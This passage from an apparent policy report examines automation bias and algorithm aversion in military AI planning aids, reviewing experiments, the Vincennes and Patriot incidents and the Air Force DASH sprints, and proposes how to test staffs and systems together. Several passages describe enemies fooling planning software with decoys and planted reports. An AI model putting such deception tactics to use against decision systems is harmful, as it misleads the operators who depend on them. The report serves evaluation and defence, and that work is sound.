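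A person can rely on a system without trusting it. A staff officer may follow advice she doubts because there is no time to plan by hand. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) finds that senior officers may also approve systems they do not trust.

Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) draw a similar distinction between trust and trustworthiness for Pentagon testers in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*. But the official definition of trustworthiness they quote concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An AI planner could meet that definition by keeping its data secret, intact and available, and still recommend attacking north every time.

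The right amount of trust in a system depends on the conditions, so more trust is a poor goal. Suppose the enemy jams communications in one case in ten, and a planning system gives sound advice in 95 per cent of cases when communications are clear and 60 per cent when they are jammed. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a staff working alone gets 75 per cent right in both conditions, although jamming would hurt people's performance too.

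| Staff's habit | Clear | Jammed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the system | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follow the system | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Follow it only when communications are clear | 95% | 75% | 93% |

A staff that never follows the system would gain from trusting it more. A staff that always follows it may know its average performance exactly, but whenever the enemy is jamming, that staff does 15 points worse than it could. Lee and See would say this staff's trust is calibrated but has poor resolution, because it does not change when the system's capability changes. Most of this harm is not visible in the overall figures, where the second and third habits differ by only 1.5 points.

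### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system more than its performance justifies. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the staff defends the northern bridge because the system recommends it, despite a scout's report of boats in the south. In an error of omission, nobody looks south because no alert has appeared. Errors of omission are probably the greater danger when the enemy does something unexpected, because a system that did not predict a move is unlikely to issue an alert about it.

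One common explanation for why people defer to a machine is that taking a ready-made answer saves mental effort. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe another, called moral buffering, in which people defer so that they can share the blame if the decision goes badly.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured reliance on advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, but randomized whether its advice was right.

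Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it, and that those who know more rely on it more appropriately.

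The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests, because it includes every change of answer, even those from wrong to right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Many participants who switched to a wrong answer may therefore have made a sound decision given what they knew at the time.

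In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The rates were about 8 and 18 per cent when the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

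The difference is large, but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors, and the two groups took part about three years apart. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but their study design cannot establish that. Both groups reported almost the same trust in AI (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the twofold difference in behaviour.

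Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 cadet trials nearly equal the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). If the count includes all those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who already had the right answer.

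### Rejecting good advice after a visible error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system in favour of a worse human judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Later experiments by the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Officers may likewise be more willing to use a planning aid that lets them edit a course of action, whether or not their edits improve the plan.

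*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) used a task closer to military work. Participants searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated detector. They initially expected the detector to perform well, but after watching it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

How much trust people lose in a system depends on which of its errors they can recognise. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an aid lost more trust when it failed at something its users found easy. If planning software sends a fuel truck across a bridge that everyone knows is down, the staff will notice at once, and a later check may catch the mistake before it does any harm. If good decoys lead the software to defend the wrong bridge, the plan may look sensible to everyone. The staff may therefore lose trust in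 the software because of a harmless error but continue to trust it after a dangerous one.

A visible failure does not always reduce reliance. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had just seen it navigate badly. People who would reject a forecasting model when they have time to think may accept almost any guidance when they are frightened and rushed, as staff in a headquarters under attack would be.

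Trust recovers slowly after a failure, even when an operator counts the system's successes and failures fairly. A system that has been right 19 times out of 20 has a success rate of 95 per cent. One more failure lowers that to about 90 per cent, and it takes 19 correct recommendations in a row to raise it to 95 again. At two recommendations a day, that is more than nine days. Slow recovery is therefore not by itself a sign that the operator is prejudiced against machines.

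Trust can also recover while a fault persists. Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with a faulty pump. Trust fell when the fault appeared, then rose again while it continued, apparently because operators learned to work around it. This renewed trust is reasonable if the fault is constant, but much less safe if an enemy can change the fault, for example by moving its jammers after the staff has learned which reports to ignore.

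### Soldiers who are wary from the start

Some military personnel discount a system before it has made any mistake. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no automation bias.

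The participants' decisions are better evidence than opinions about AI, but no lives depended on them. A lower approval rate is also not necessarily an error. To show that people undervalued the system, an experiment would need to establish that its information was as good as the officers' and then compare approval rates for sound and unsound strikes.

Accounts of real operations have suggested the opposite behaviour. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender, a system used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, headquarters' rules may have mattered more than any individual's trust.

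Dobos and colleagues found that labels like those from image-recognition software made no detectable difference to whether officer cadets decided to shoot. They showed each of 81 Australian cadets 12 short films in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops. Some films had labels, and some of the labels were wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves. The sample may have been too small to detect a small effect, and the result may not apply to brigade staff, who cannot look at a screen and see where the enemy's reserve is.

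*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary military AI systems. The systems differed in nine features, including precision, human control, casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers also gave higher ratings to systems that gathered intelligence than to those that carried out strikes, and to systems that kept some human control or came under international regulation.

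These ratings are stated attitudes, since no officer had to act on a system's advice. Lushenko also told the officers how precise each system was, whereas operators in the field have to work that out themselves. The survey therefore shows that officers value precision, but not whether they would notice a system becoming less precise.

Most of the military evidence on operators' behaviour comes from decisions about a single aircraft, person or target. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and reassuring findings may not carry over either. A cadet can compare an aircraft's tail with a picture in seconds, but checking a course of action with hundreds of supporting tasks takes hours. Staffs may therefore defer to an AI planner more than these experiments suggest.

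### Explanations and displayed confidence

In the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who learned why the detector might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore repair trust without matching it to the system's reliability. Suppose a planning system recommends the wrong bridge and its developer explains that heavy rain had disrupted the sensors. The staff may forgive the error and keep following the system's recommendations in heavy rain, even though the same error could happen again.

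Statements about testing can have a similar effect. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent respectively. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and it usually would be. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases. Describing a planning system as extensively tested would be similarly uninformative if the tests had left out the conditions its operators now face.

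In the nine-country experiment, people with above-average trust in AI responded to the description of the adviser's testing, while those with below-average trust mostly relied on their general opinion of AI. Publishing test results may therefore do little to change the minds of the operators who most underrate a system.

Showing the system's confidence can help people decide when to follow it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave participants an AI's predictions about people's incomes, with or without a confidence score. The score helped them judge how much to trust each prediction, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. When the AI was unsure, participants often had no better information of their own. A brigade staff missing the same reports as its software would be in the same position.

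Displaying the software's confidence can do harm when the software is confidently wrong, as the Go program KataGo was when it fell for the ring attack. A warning about the evidence may be more useful than a single confidence score. For example, staff can check the warning "Both reports come from the same drone", and it stays true even if the software has drawn the wrong conclusion from the reports.

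Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the best designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to check the output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. For a planning aid, this suggests asking staff, before they accept a plan, to name the report that would change their minds. A long account of the software's reasoning could impress them without giving them anything to verify.

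### When reliability drops only in some conditions

Staff would find it difficult to learn from experience that the planning system is right in 95 per cent of clear cases but only 60 per cent of jammed ones. In 50 recommendations, they would typically see 45 clear cases with about 2.25 errors, and 5 jammed cases with 2 errors. Someone who remembered only the failures would see them split about evenly and find no connection with jamming. There is also an 8 per cent chance that the system would be right in all five jammed cases, and then even a careful record would make it look robust.

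Real staffs get worse feedback than this. They may never learn whether the plan they rejected would have done better, and a lucky victory makes bad advice look good. The jammed cases may also all occur in a single night of fighting, when nobody is keeping records.

Experiments suggest that people tend to blend their impressions of different aids even when they have the information to tell them apart. Keller and Rice (2010) had participants in a simulated flight monitor several gauges, each with its own automated aid, and only some of the aids were perfectly reliable. Participants treated the perfect aids much as they treated the faulty ones, as though they were all one system. The study compared different aids rather than the same aid under different conditions, so it is only indirect evidence about jamming. Still, a planning system that gives every recommendation in the same format, whatever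 the state of its inputs, offers operators even fewer clues about which advice deserves less trust.

Operators therefore need more than their own experience. Testers can give them the failure rate under jamming, and the software can display that rate when jamming begins. Because the software cannot detect some deceptions, staff also need to routinely ask which single source a plan depends on.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

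On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a harmful case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

The US Navy's formal investigation (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes a somewhat different failure. Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly as it climbed and received a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but did not label the aircraft an airliner. One operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Intelligence had warned of F-14s at the airfield the airliner had just left. The investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and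 unconscious distortion of the data to fit expectations may have played a major role.

The design of the Aegis display probably mattered more than the crew's trust in the system. More trust would not have saved the airliner, because the crew believed they were reporting what Aegis showed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on others to read it aloud from smaller displays. A clear sign that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted their mistaken reports. Testers of a planning system should therefore check that operators under stress can say what it is recommending and why, before drawing conclusions from whether the operators agreed.

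The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq are a clearer case of over-reliance. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, encouraged by an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot system then classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004). The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

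That training made more sense for the war the Army had expected. A Defense Science Board task force (2005), advising the Pentagon, found that the crews' largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

A hypothetical error rate shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that gives about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false. With 900 real missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The software would recognise aircraft equally well in both wars, but firing on every alarm would be a reasonable bet only in the war with 900 missiles. Crews cannot adjust for this unless someone tells them how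 common real attacks are.

### Whether robustness earns trust

Nagy argues that a recommender must earn trust in wargames and live tests before anyone uses it in battle. A good record is a better reason for trust than a good explanation. But a long run of success can leave operators less prepared for the next failure. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

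In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants flew a simulator while an automated monitor checked the engine gauges for faults. Participants whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with about 33 per cent for those whose monitor had constant reliability. Some people in the constant group had a monitor that missed nearly half the faults, so consistent performance may make operators less attentive even when that performance is poor.

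If those detection rates carried over to a planning staff, more errors could get through with a more reliable system. Suppose an old system gives bad advice in 5 per cent of cases and the staff catches 82 per cent of it. About 0.9 bad plans get through per 100 recommendations. A new system gives bad advice in only 2 per cent of cases, but the staff has relaxed and catches only 33 per cent of it, so about 1.3 get through. If the new system gave bad advice in only 0.5 per cent of cases, the figure would fall to about 0.3, even at the lower catch rate. Robustness is still worth having, but a modest improvement may not make up for the loss of vigilance.

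The remaining failures may also be harder to catch. Developers tend to fix common and obvious faults first, which leaves the failures caused by unfamiliar tactics and well-prepared deceptions. Operators will have had the least practice with these and may have little time to respond. Dobos and colleagues describe a related fear that soldiers who delegate ethical decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them. Planning by hand also takes practice, and officers who have not done it for a year will be slower when the system abstains.

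An enemy can exploit both trust and distrust. It could leave a system's inputs alone for months while the staff learns to follow the system's advice, then plant false reports just before the main attack. It could also provoke a series of small, obvious mistakes to make the staff abandon a useful system. Nagy notes that an adversary may want its opponent to mistrust the opponent's own AI. Creating mistrust could be much easier than fooling the software about where an attack will come, since the commander might need to see only one absurd recommendation.

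Exercises can reduce both risks if operators see the system fail when little is at stake. Some failures should look harmless and others convincing, and they should happen under conditions that operators can later recognise. For example, an officer who has lost a bridge to decoys in an exercise has a reason to check the south, even after a hundred good recommendations.

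## Testing the operators and the system together

A bad recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it, so testing the software alone can't establish how well a headquarters will perform when using it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technical product rather than on how operators work with it. Closing that gap requires a trial that measures what the operators and the system each add to their joint performance.

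### Three ways to plan the same scenario

Testers run each scenario in three ways. In the first, a staff plans alone with its usual tools. In the second, the system plans alone and a controller carries out its top recommendation unchanged. In the third, a staff uses the system and makes the final decision. All three runs of a scenario use the same reports and time limit. Some scenarios have normal inputs, some have degraded inputs, and some contain an enemy move that neither the system nor the staff met in training. That move should follow a script, because a person playing the enemy freely would act differently in each run.

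In an invented trial, the shares of sound decisions might look like this:

| Condition | Staff alone | System alone | Staff with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 75% | 95% | 93% |
| Degraded inputs | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Unexpected enemy move | 65% | 50% | 52% |

The system raises the staff's score by 18 points in normal conditions, but lowers it by 8 when inputs degrade and by 13 when the enemy does something new. An average that weights the three conditions equally hides these effects, because the staff scores 70 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the system. In each condition, the system's score alone is within 2 points of the staff's score with it, which suggests that operators almost always follow the system. Without the scores for the staff alone, testers would see only that operators improved slightly on the system in hard conditions.

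A staff can't plan the same scenario twice, because it would remember the first attempt. Suppose testers have 12 staffs and two scenarios for each condition. Six staffs plan one scenario of each pair alone and the other with the system, and the remaining six do the reverse. Each scenario then yields six plans made without the system and six made with it.

Half the staffs should also start with the system and half without it. If every staff plans alone first, and practice adds 6 points to scores in the second half of the trial, those 6 points will look like an effect of the system. Balancing the order gives both methods the same benefit from practice. However, a staff that has seen the system's plans may still reuse the ideas when it later plans alone. If testers suspect this, they can compare only the first half of each staff's trial, but that discards half the data.

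Even this trial, with its 72 staff plans, is small. Each condition has 12 plans per method. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 8, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each staff with itself improves the precision somewhat.

The judges should not know who or what produced a plan, or how the battle ended. Software tends to write longer and tidier plans than tired officers do, so an assistant can put every plan into the same template. Testers can then ask the judges to guess the author of each plan. If they guess much better than chance, the scoring was not blind. Neither the developers nor the operators in the trial should be judges.

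### Failures without a warning

Operators in a trial should know, as they would in service, that the system can make mistakes, but they should not know when to expect one. A warning that the next scenario contains false reports would make them check everything, and the trial would measure how well they check when suspicious. In a war they might have followed a hundred good recommendations before the first dangerous one, which is when automation bias probably does the most harm.

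After a staff has seen the system fail once, it is on guard, so later failures don't show how it would respond to a first one. Twelve staffs therefore provide only 12 observations of a first failure, and if 4 of them follow the bad advice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent. Testers should report the first failure separately and place it late, after a run of sound recommendations, because an enemy who wanted to exploit the staff's trust would also wait for it to build.

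The operators also need some way to discover the fault, such as a scout's report of boats in the south that the system has ignored. If nothing available to them contradicts the recommendation, accepting it is not a mistake. The trial should also include sound recommendations that look strange. Otherwise a staff that rejects anything unusual would get a perfect score, and then fail in a battle that called for an unusual plan.

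### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is the share of unsound recommendations that operators accept, and under-reliance is the share of sound ones that they reject. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Unsound | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Acceptance = 90 / 100 = 90%

Under-reliance = 4 / 80 = 5%

Over-reliance = 14 / 20 = 70%

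Reporting only the 90 per cent acceptance rate could mislead a programme office into concluding that operators trust a good system, because teams that rely on the system in different ways can have the same rate. A team that accepted all 80 sound recommendations and 10 of the 20 unsound ones would also score 90 per cent, with no under-reliance and 50 per cent over-reliance. A team that accepted 90 per cent of recommendations at random would match it too. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and unsound recommendations is more useful because it measures whether operators can tell good advice from bad. Here the gap is 95 − 70 = 25 points, and for the random team it is zero.

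If this staff's own plans are sound 75 per cent of the time when it rejects a recommendation, it reaches 83.5 sound decisions per 100: 76 from accepting sound recommendations, 3 from rejecting sound ones and 4.5 from rejecting unsound ones. Always following the system would give 80. Rejecting the 14 unsound recommendations it accepted would have raised the staff's total to 94. Because there were only 20 unsound recommendations, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly lie between 46 and 88 per cent.

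Staff who accept a recommendation aren't always relying on it, because they may have already chosen the same plan. To check, testers can ask for the staff's own choice before the recommendation appears. If 5 of the 14 bad plans the staff accepted matched their own choice, the system changed their minds in 9 of the 15 cases where it recommended a bad plan they hadn't chosen, or 60 per cent. Writing down a choice first may make people more attached to it, so testers might do this in only half the scenarios. They should also record edited plans separately and grade the edited version.

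The time to notice a fault runs from when contradictory evidence reaches the staff to when someone questions the recommendation. An average that leaves out staffs that never noticed can badly mislead. If 4 of 10 staffs notice within 5 minutes and the other 6 never notice in a 30-minute scenario, the average for the 4 is at most 5 minutes, but the median for all 10 is more than 30. Testers should also compare the time with the deadline, since noticing the mistake is little help after the reserve has driven to the wrong bridge.

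Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called NASA-TLX. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the testers combine the ratings into one score. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes its use with Air Force personnel who faced cyber-attacks during simulated missions with unmanned ground vehicles. A lower score isn't always an improvement, because operators who stop checking the original reports also have less to do. The score is easier to interpret alongside a count of how many of those reports the operators opened.

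The trial should be judged on team decision quality, which is the avoidable loss of the plan that the staff finally adopts, because the other measures mostly explain why a team did well or badly. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) is a partial model. It compared how many targets teams found and how much area they covered with and without software advice, and it also measured workload. Operators followed the advice in most instances, but we can't tell whether they were using good judgement or just deferring to the software unless the experimenters also count bad advice. The operators completed their four scenarios in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results.

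### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force has run some of the most relevant public experiments. Three times in 2025, its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brought software developers together in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The developers had about two weeks or less to build each set of tools.

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
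|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Build complete courses of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Reported speed | Team's decision time fell sevenfold | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
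| Reported quality | Machine errors on par with human errors | Accuracy on par with people | Best tool 97% viable and valid, people 48% |

In DASH 1, battle managers first fought a scenario with their existing tools, then similar ones with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Decision time also fell sevenfold. Because the software always came second, practice and any difference in scenario difficulty could explain part of these gains, but probably not all of the fall in decision time.

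The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At roughly 300 solutions per problem, an operator who spent 10 seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem. In one case, correcting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 300 options would contain about 90 bad ones, so how the tool ranks the options matters more than how many it finds.

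The published speeds for DASH 2 differ widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Major General Robert Claude said that the tools took about 8 seconds to generate 10 plans, while people took about 16 minutes to generate 3. By those figures, the tools finished 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares plans per minute instead and calculates a 400-fold difference. None of these numbers includes the time a careful operator would need to check the output.

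Claude also warned that not all of the machines' plans were viable. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. Only someone who knows the weapon would catch this mistake. One sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, which the scenarios included. Claude blamed the machines' errors partly on the two-week schedule and expected later tools to make fewer.

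DASH 3 produced the most striking numbers. In a release from the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, Ohlund said that the machines were up to 90 per cent faster and that the best of them reached 97 per cent viability and tactical validity. Some press accounts have swapped the two figures. The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical people, and picking the highest score also favours tools that happened to do well by luck. If seven tools were each right 85 per cent of the time on average and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93 per cent. The release does not give the number of plans or operators, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell how much luck mattered.

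Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most of them had trained mainly for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The 48 per cent figure therefore comes from operators working on unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and a practised joint staff would probably do better.

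The company that scored 97 per cent had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance before the run, so part of its success was due to the people who prepared its data. During a battle, reports would arrive too quickly and in too many forms for developers to tidy them by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

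The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Its release doesn't identify the judges or state whether they knew which plans came from software, which matters because tactical validity is partly a matter of opinion. It also doesn't describe any trial with missing, late, contradictory or planted intelligence. The closest equivalent was weather, which the simulation couldn't fully represent, so controllers manually announced effects such as an airfield closure. That tests whether a planner can adjust to accurate bad news, which is much easier than noticing a false report. In DASH 2, tools sometimes failed to recognise a message, but this wasn't part of a planned test.

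DASH 3's headline figures compare people with machines. The release gives no viability figure for plans that operators completed with the tools' help, which is the most important missing result for this section. It does describe trust rising steadily. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her reaction may have been sensible, but nobody can judge it without knowing how often operators corrected the other 20 per cent.

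Later experiments have been more complicated but have not yet publicly filled this gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools, each from a different developer, into one workflow. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time, so operators would need to catch errors between the steps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that operators also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve the software quickly, but it is a poor way to evaluate it. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, but by then the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple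 AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way.

In a more recent sprint, controllers changed the rules of engagement during the fight, and software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers plan to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Tests using such problems would be a good place to add false reports and blind judges.

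### Instruments from MITRE and the Pentagon

Pentagon testers have plenty of advice to measure human-AI teams but fewer agreed ways to do it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development, partly to avoid costly rework. Seven months later, the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) described its models and measures of such teams as not yet comprehensive or mature. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) had already found little guidance on evaluating teams at the limits of an AI system's abilities, and surprise and bad intelligence push teams to those limits.

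MITRE, a non-profit organisation that supports the Pentagon's test office, offers a trustworthiness metric made up of checklists about how developers built a system. Pomales and Charnetzki write that the lead tester completes them with the programme manager and other experts. They use one list to check whether the requirements involved the system's users, define what happens outside the model's safe operating limits, and give users a way to report problems. Each answer leads to a recommendation for the test plan. For example, testers should test the hardware up to its limits if the developer has defined them, and until it fails if not.

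The checklists can catch an omission before anyone pays for a trial, but they don't measure what operators do. A system could satisfy every item even if its operators accepted 70 per cent of its unsound advice. MITRE is still looking for partners to try the metric in pilot projects, so there is little evidence yet that a high score predicts good performance.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) comes closer to testing the whole team. CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks, which its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines briefly. One covers the AI model and another its integration with other equipment. The human systems integration framework is for assessing whether the system helps people understand their situation, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. The operational framework requires representative missions in a realistic environment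 against realistic adversaries. A trial like the one described above would draw on the last two frameworks and add degraded inputs and a surprise. The office also provides software for testing models through a program called JATIC, but this software can't replace trials with operators.

Questionnaires can add some detail. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing) presents TOAST, a nine-item scale from the Institute for Defense Analyses that covers how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. It is quick to use, but the West Point experiment is a reason not to use such a scale alone. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) adapts the questions to the particular machine and task. In a pilot, scores were higher in the condition designed to produce high scores, but some participants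 appeared to have copied and pasted their answers. The researchers are still studying how the scores relate to behaviour.

A working group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is preparing a standard for testing operators and AI systems together. Its plan, described in the society's *Proposed Standard*, includes classes of human-AI error and ways to define the conditions in which a system should work. Agreed definitions would help, because programmes may now use different terms, such as "acceptance" and "trust", for the same thing.

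### Training with known failures

Showing operators some of a system's failures during training can make them check its advice more carefully. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw occasional wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice against more of the available information, but still didn't check everything they needed to.

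The kind of failure operators see in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained 45 people with software that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them, then tested everyone a week later with both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test. This suggests that practising with a system that fails to flag problems may prepare a brigade staff poorly for one that recommends the wrong bridge.

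Written descriptions of a system's weaknesses cost less than exercises. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compared ways of familiarising people with an AI teammate before a simulated surveillance mission. People who read documentation adopted good strategies fastest, but they also became more cautious, which limited their scores. Those who practised with the AI took more risks and experimented more. It would be sensible to give operators a short account of when the system fails, then have them practise in those conditions.

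Failure training can also make staffs reject too much good advice. Suppose it cuts over-reliance in the earlier example from 70 to 30 per cent but raises under-reliance from 5 to 20 per cent. If 20 in 100 recommendations are unsound and the staffs' own plans are sound 75 per cent of the time, the number of sound decisions per 100 rises from 83.5 to 86.5. If only 5 in 100 are unsound, it falls from about 94.9 to 92.9. The training is worthwhile only if more than about 11 per cent of recommendations are unsound, or if accepting an unsound recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

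Trainers can reduce this problem by pairing each failure with a similar case in which the advice is right. For example, the staff might see two recommendations to defend the northern bridge, one based on three independent sources and one on a single drone. The comparison teaches officers to look for a particular weakness, such as reliance on one source, instead of distrusting all of the system's advice. The later trial should use kinds of failure that the trainers left out, since a staff that has practised only with decoys may have learned only to recognise decoys.

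## Deciding whether to field the system, and when to test it again

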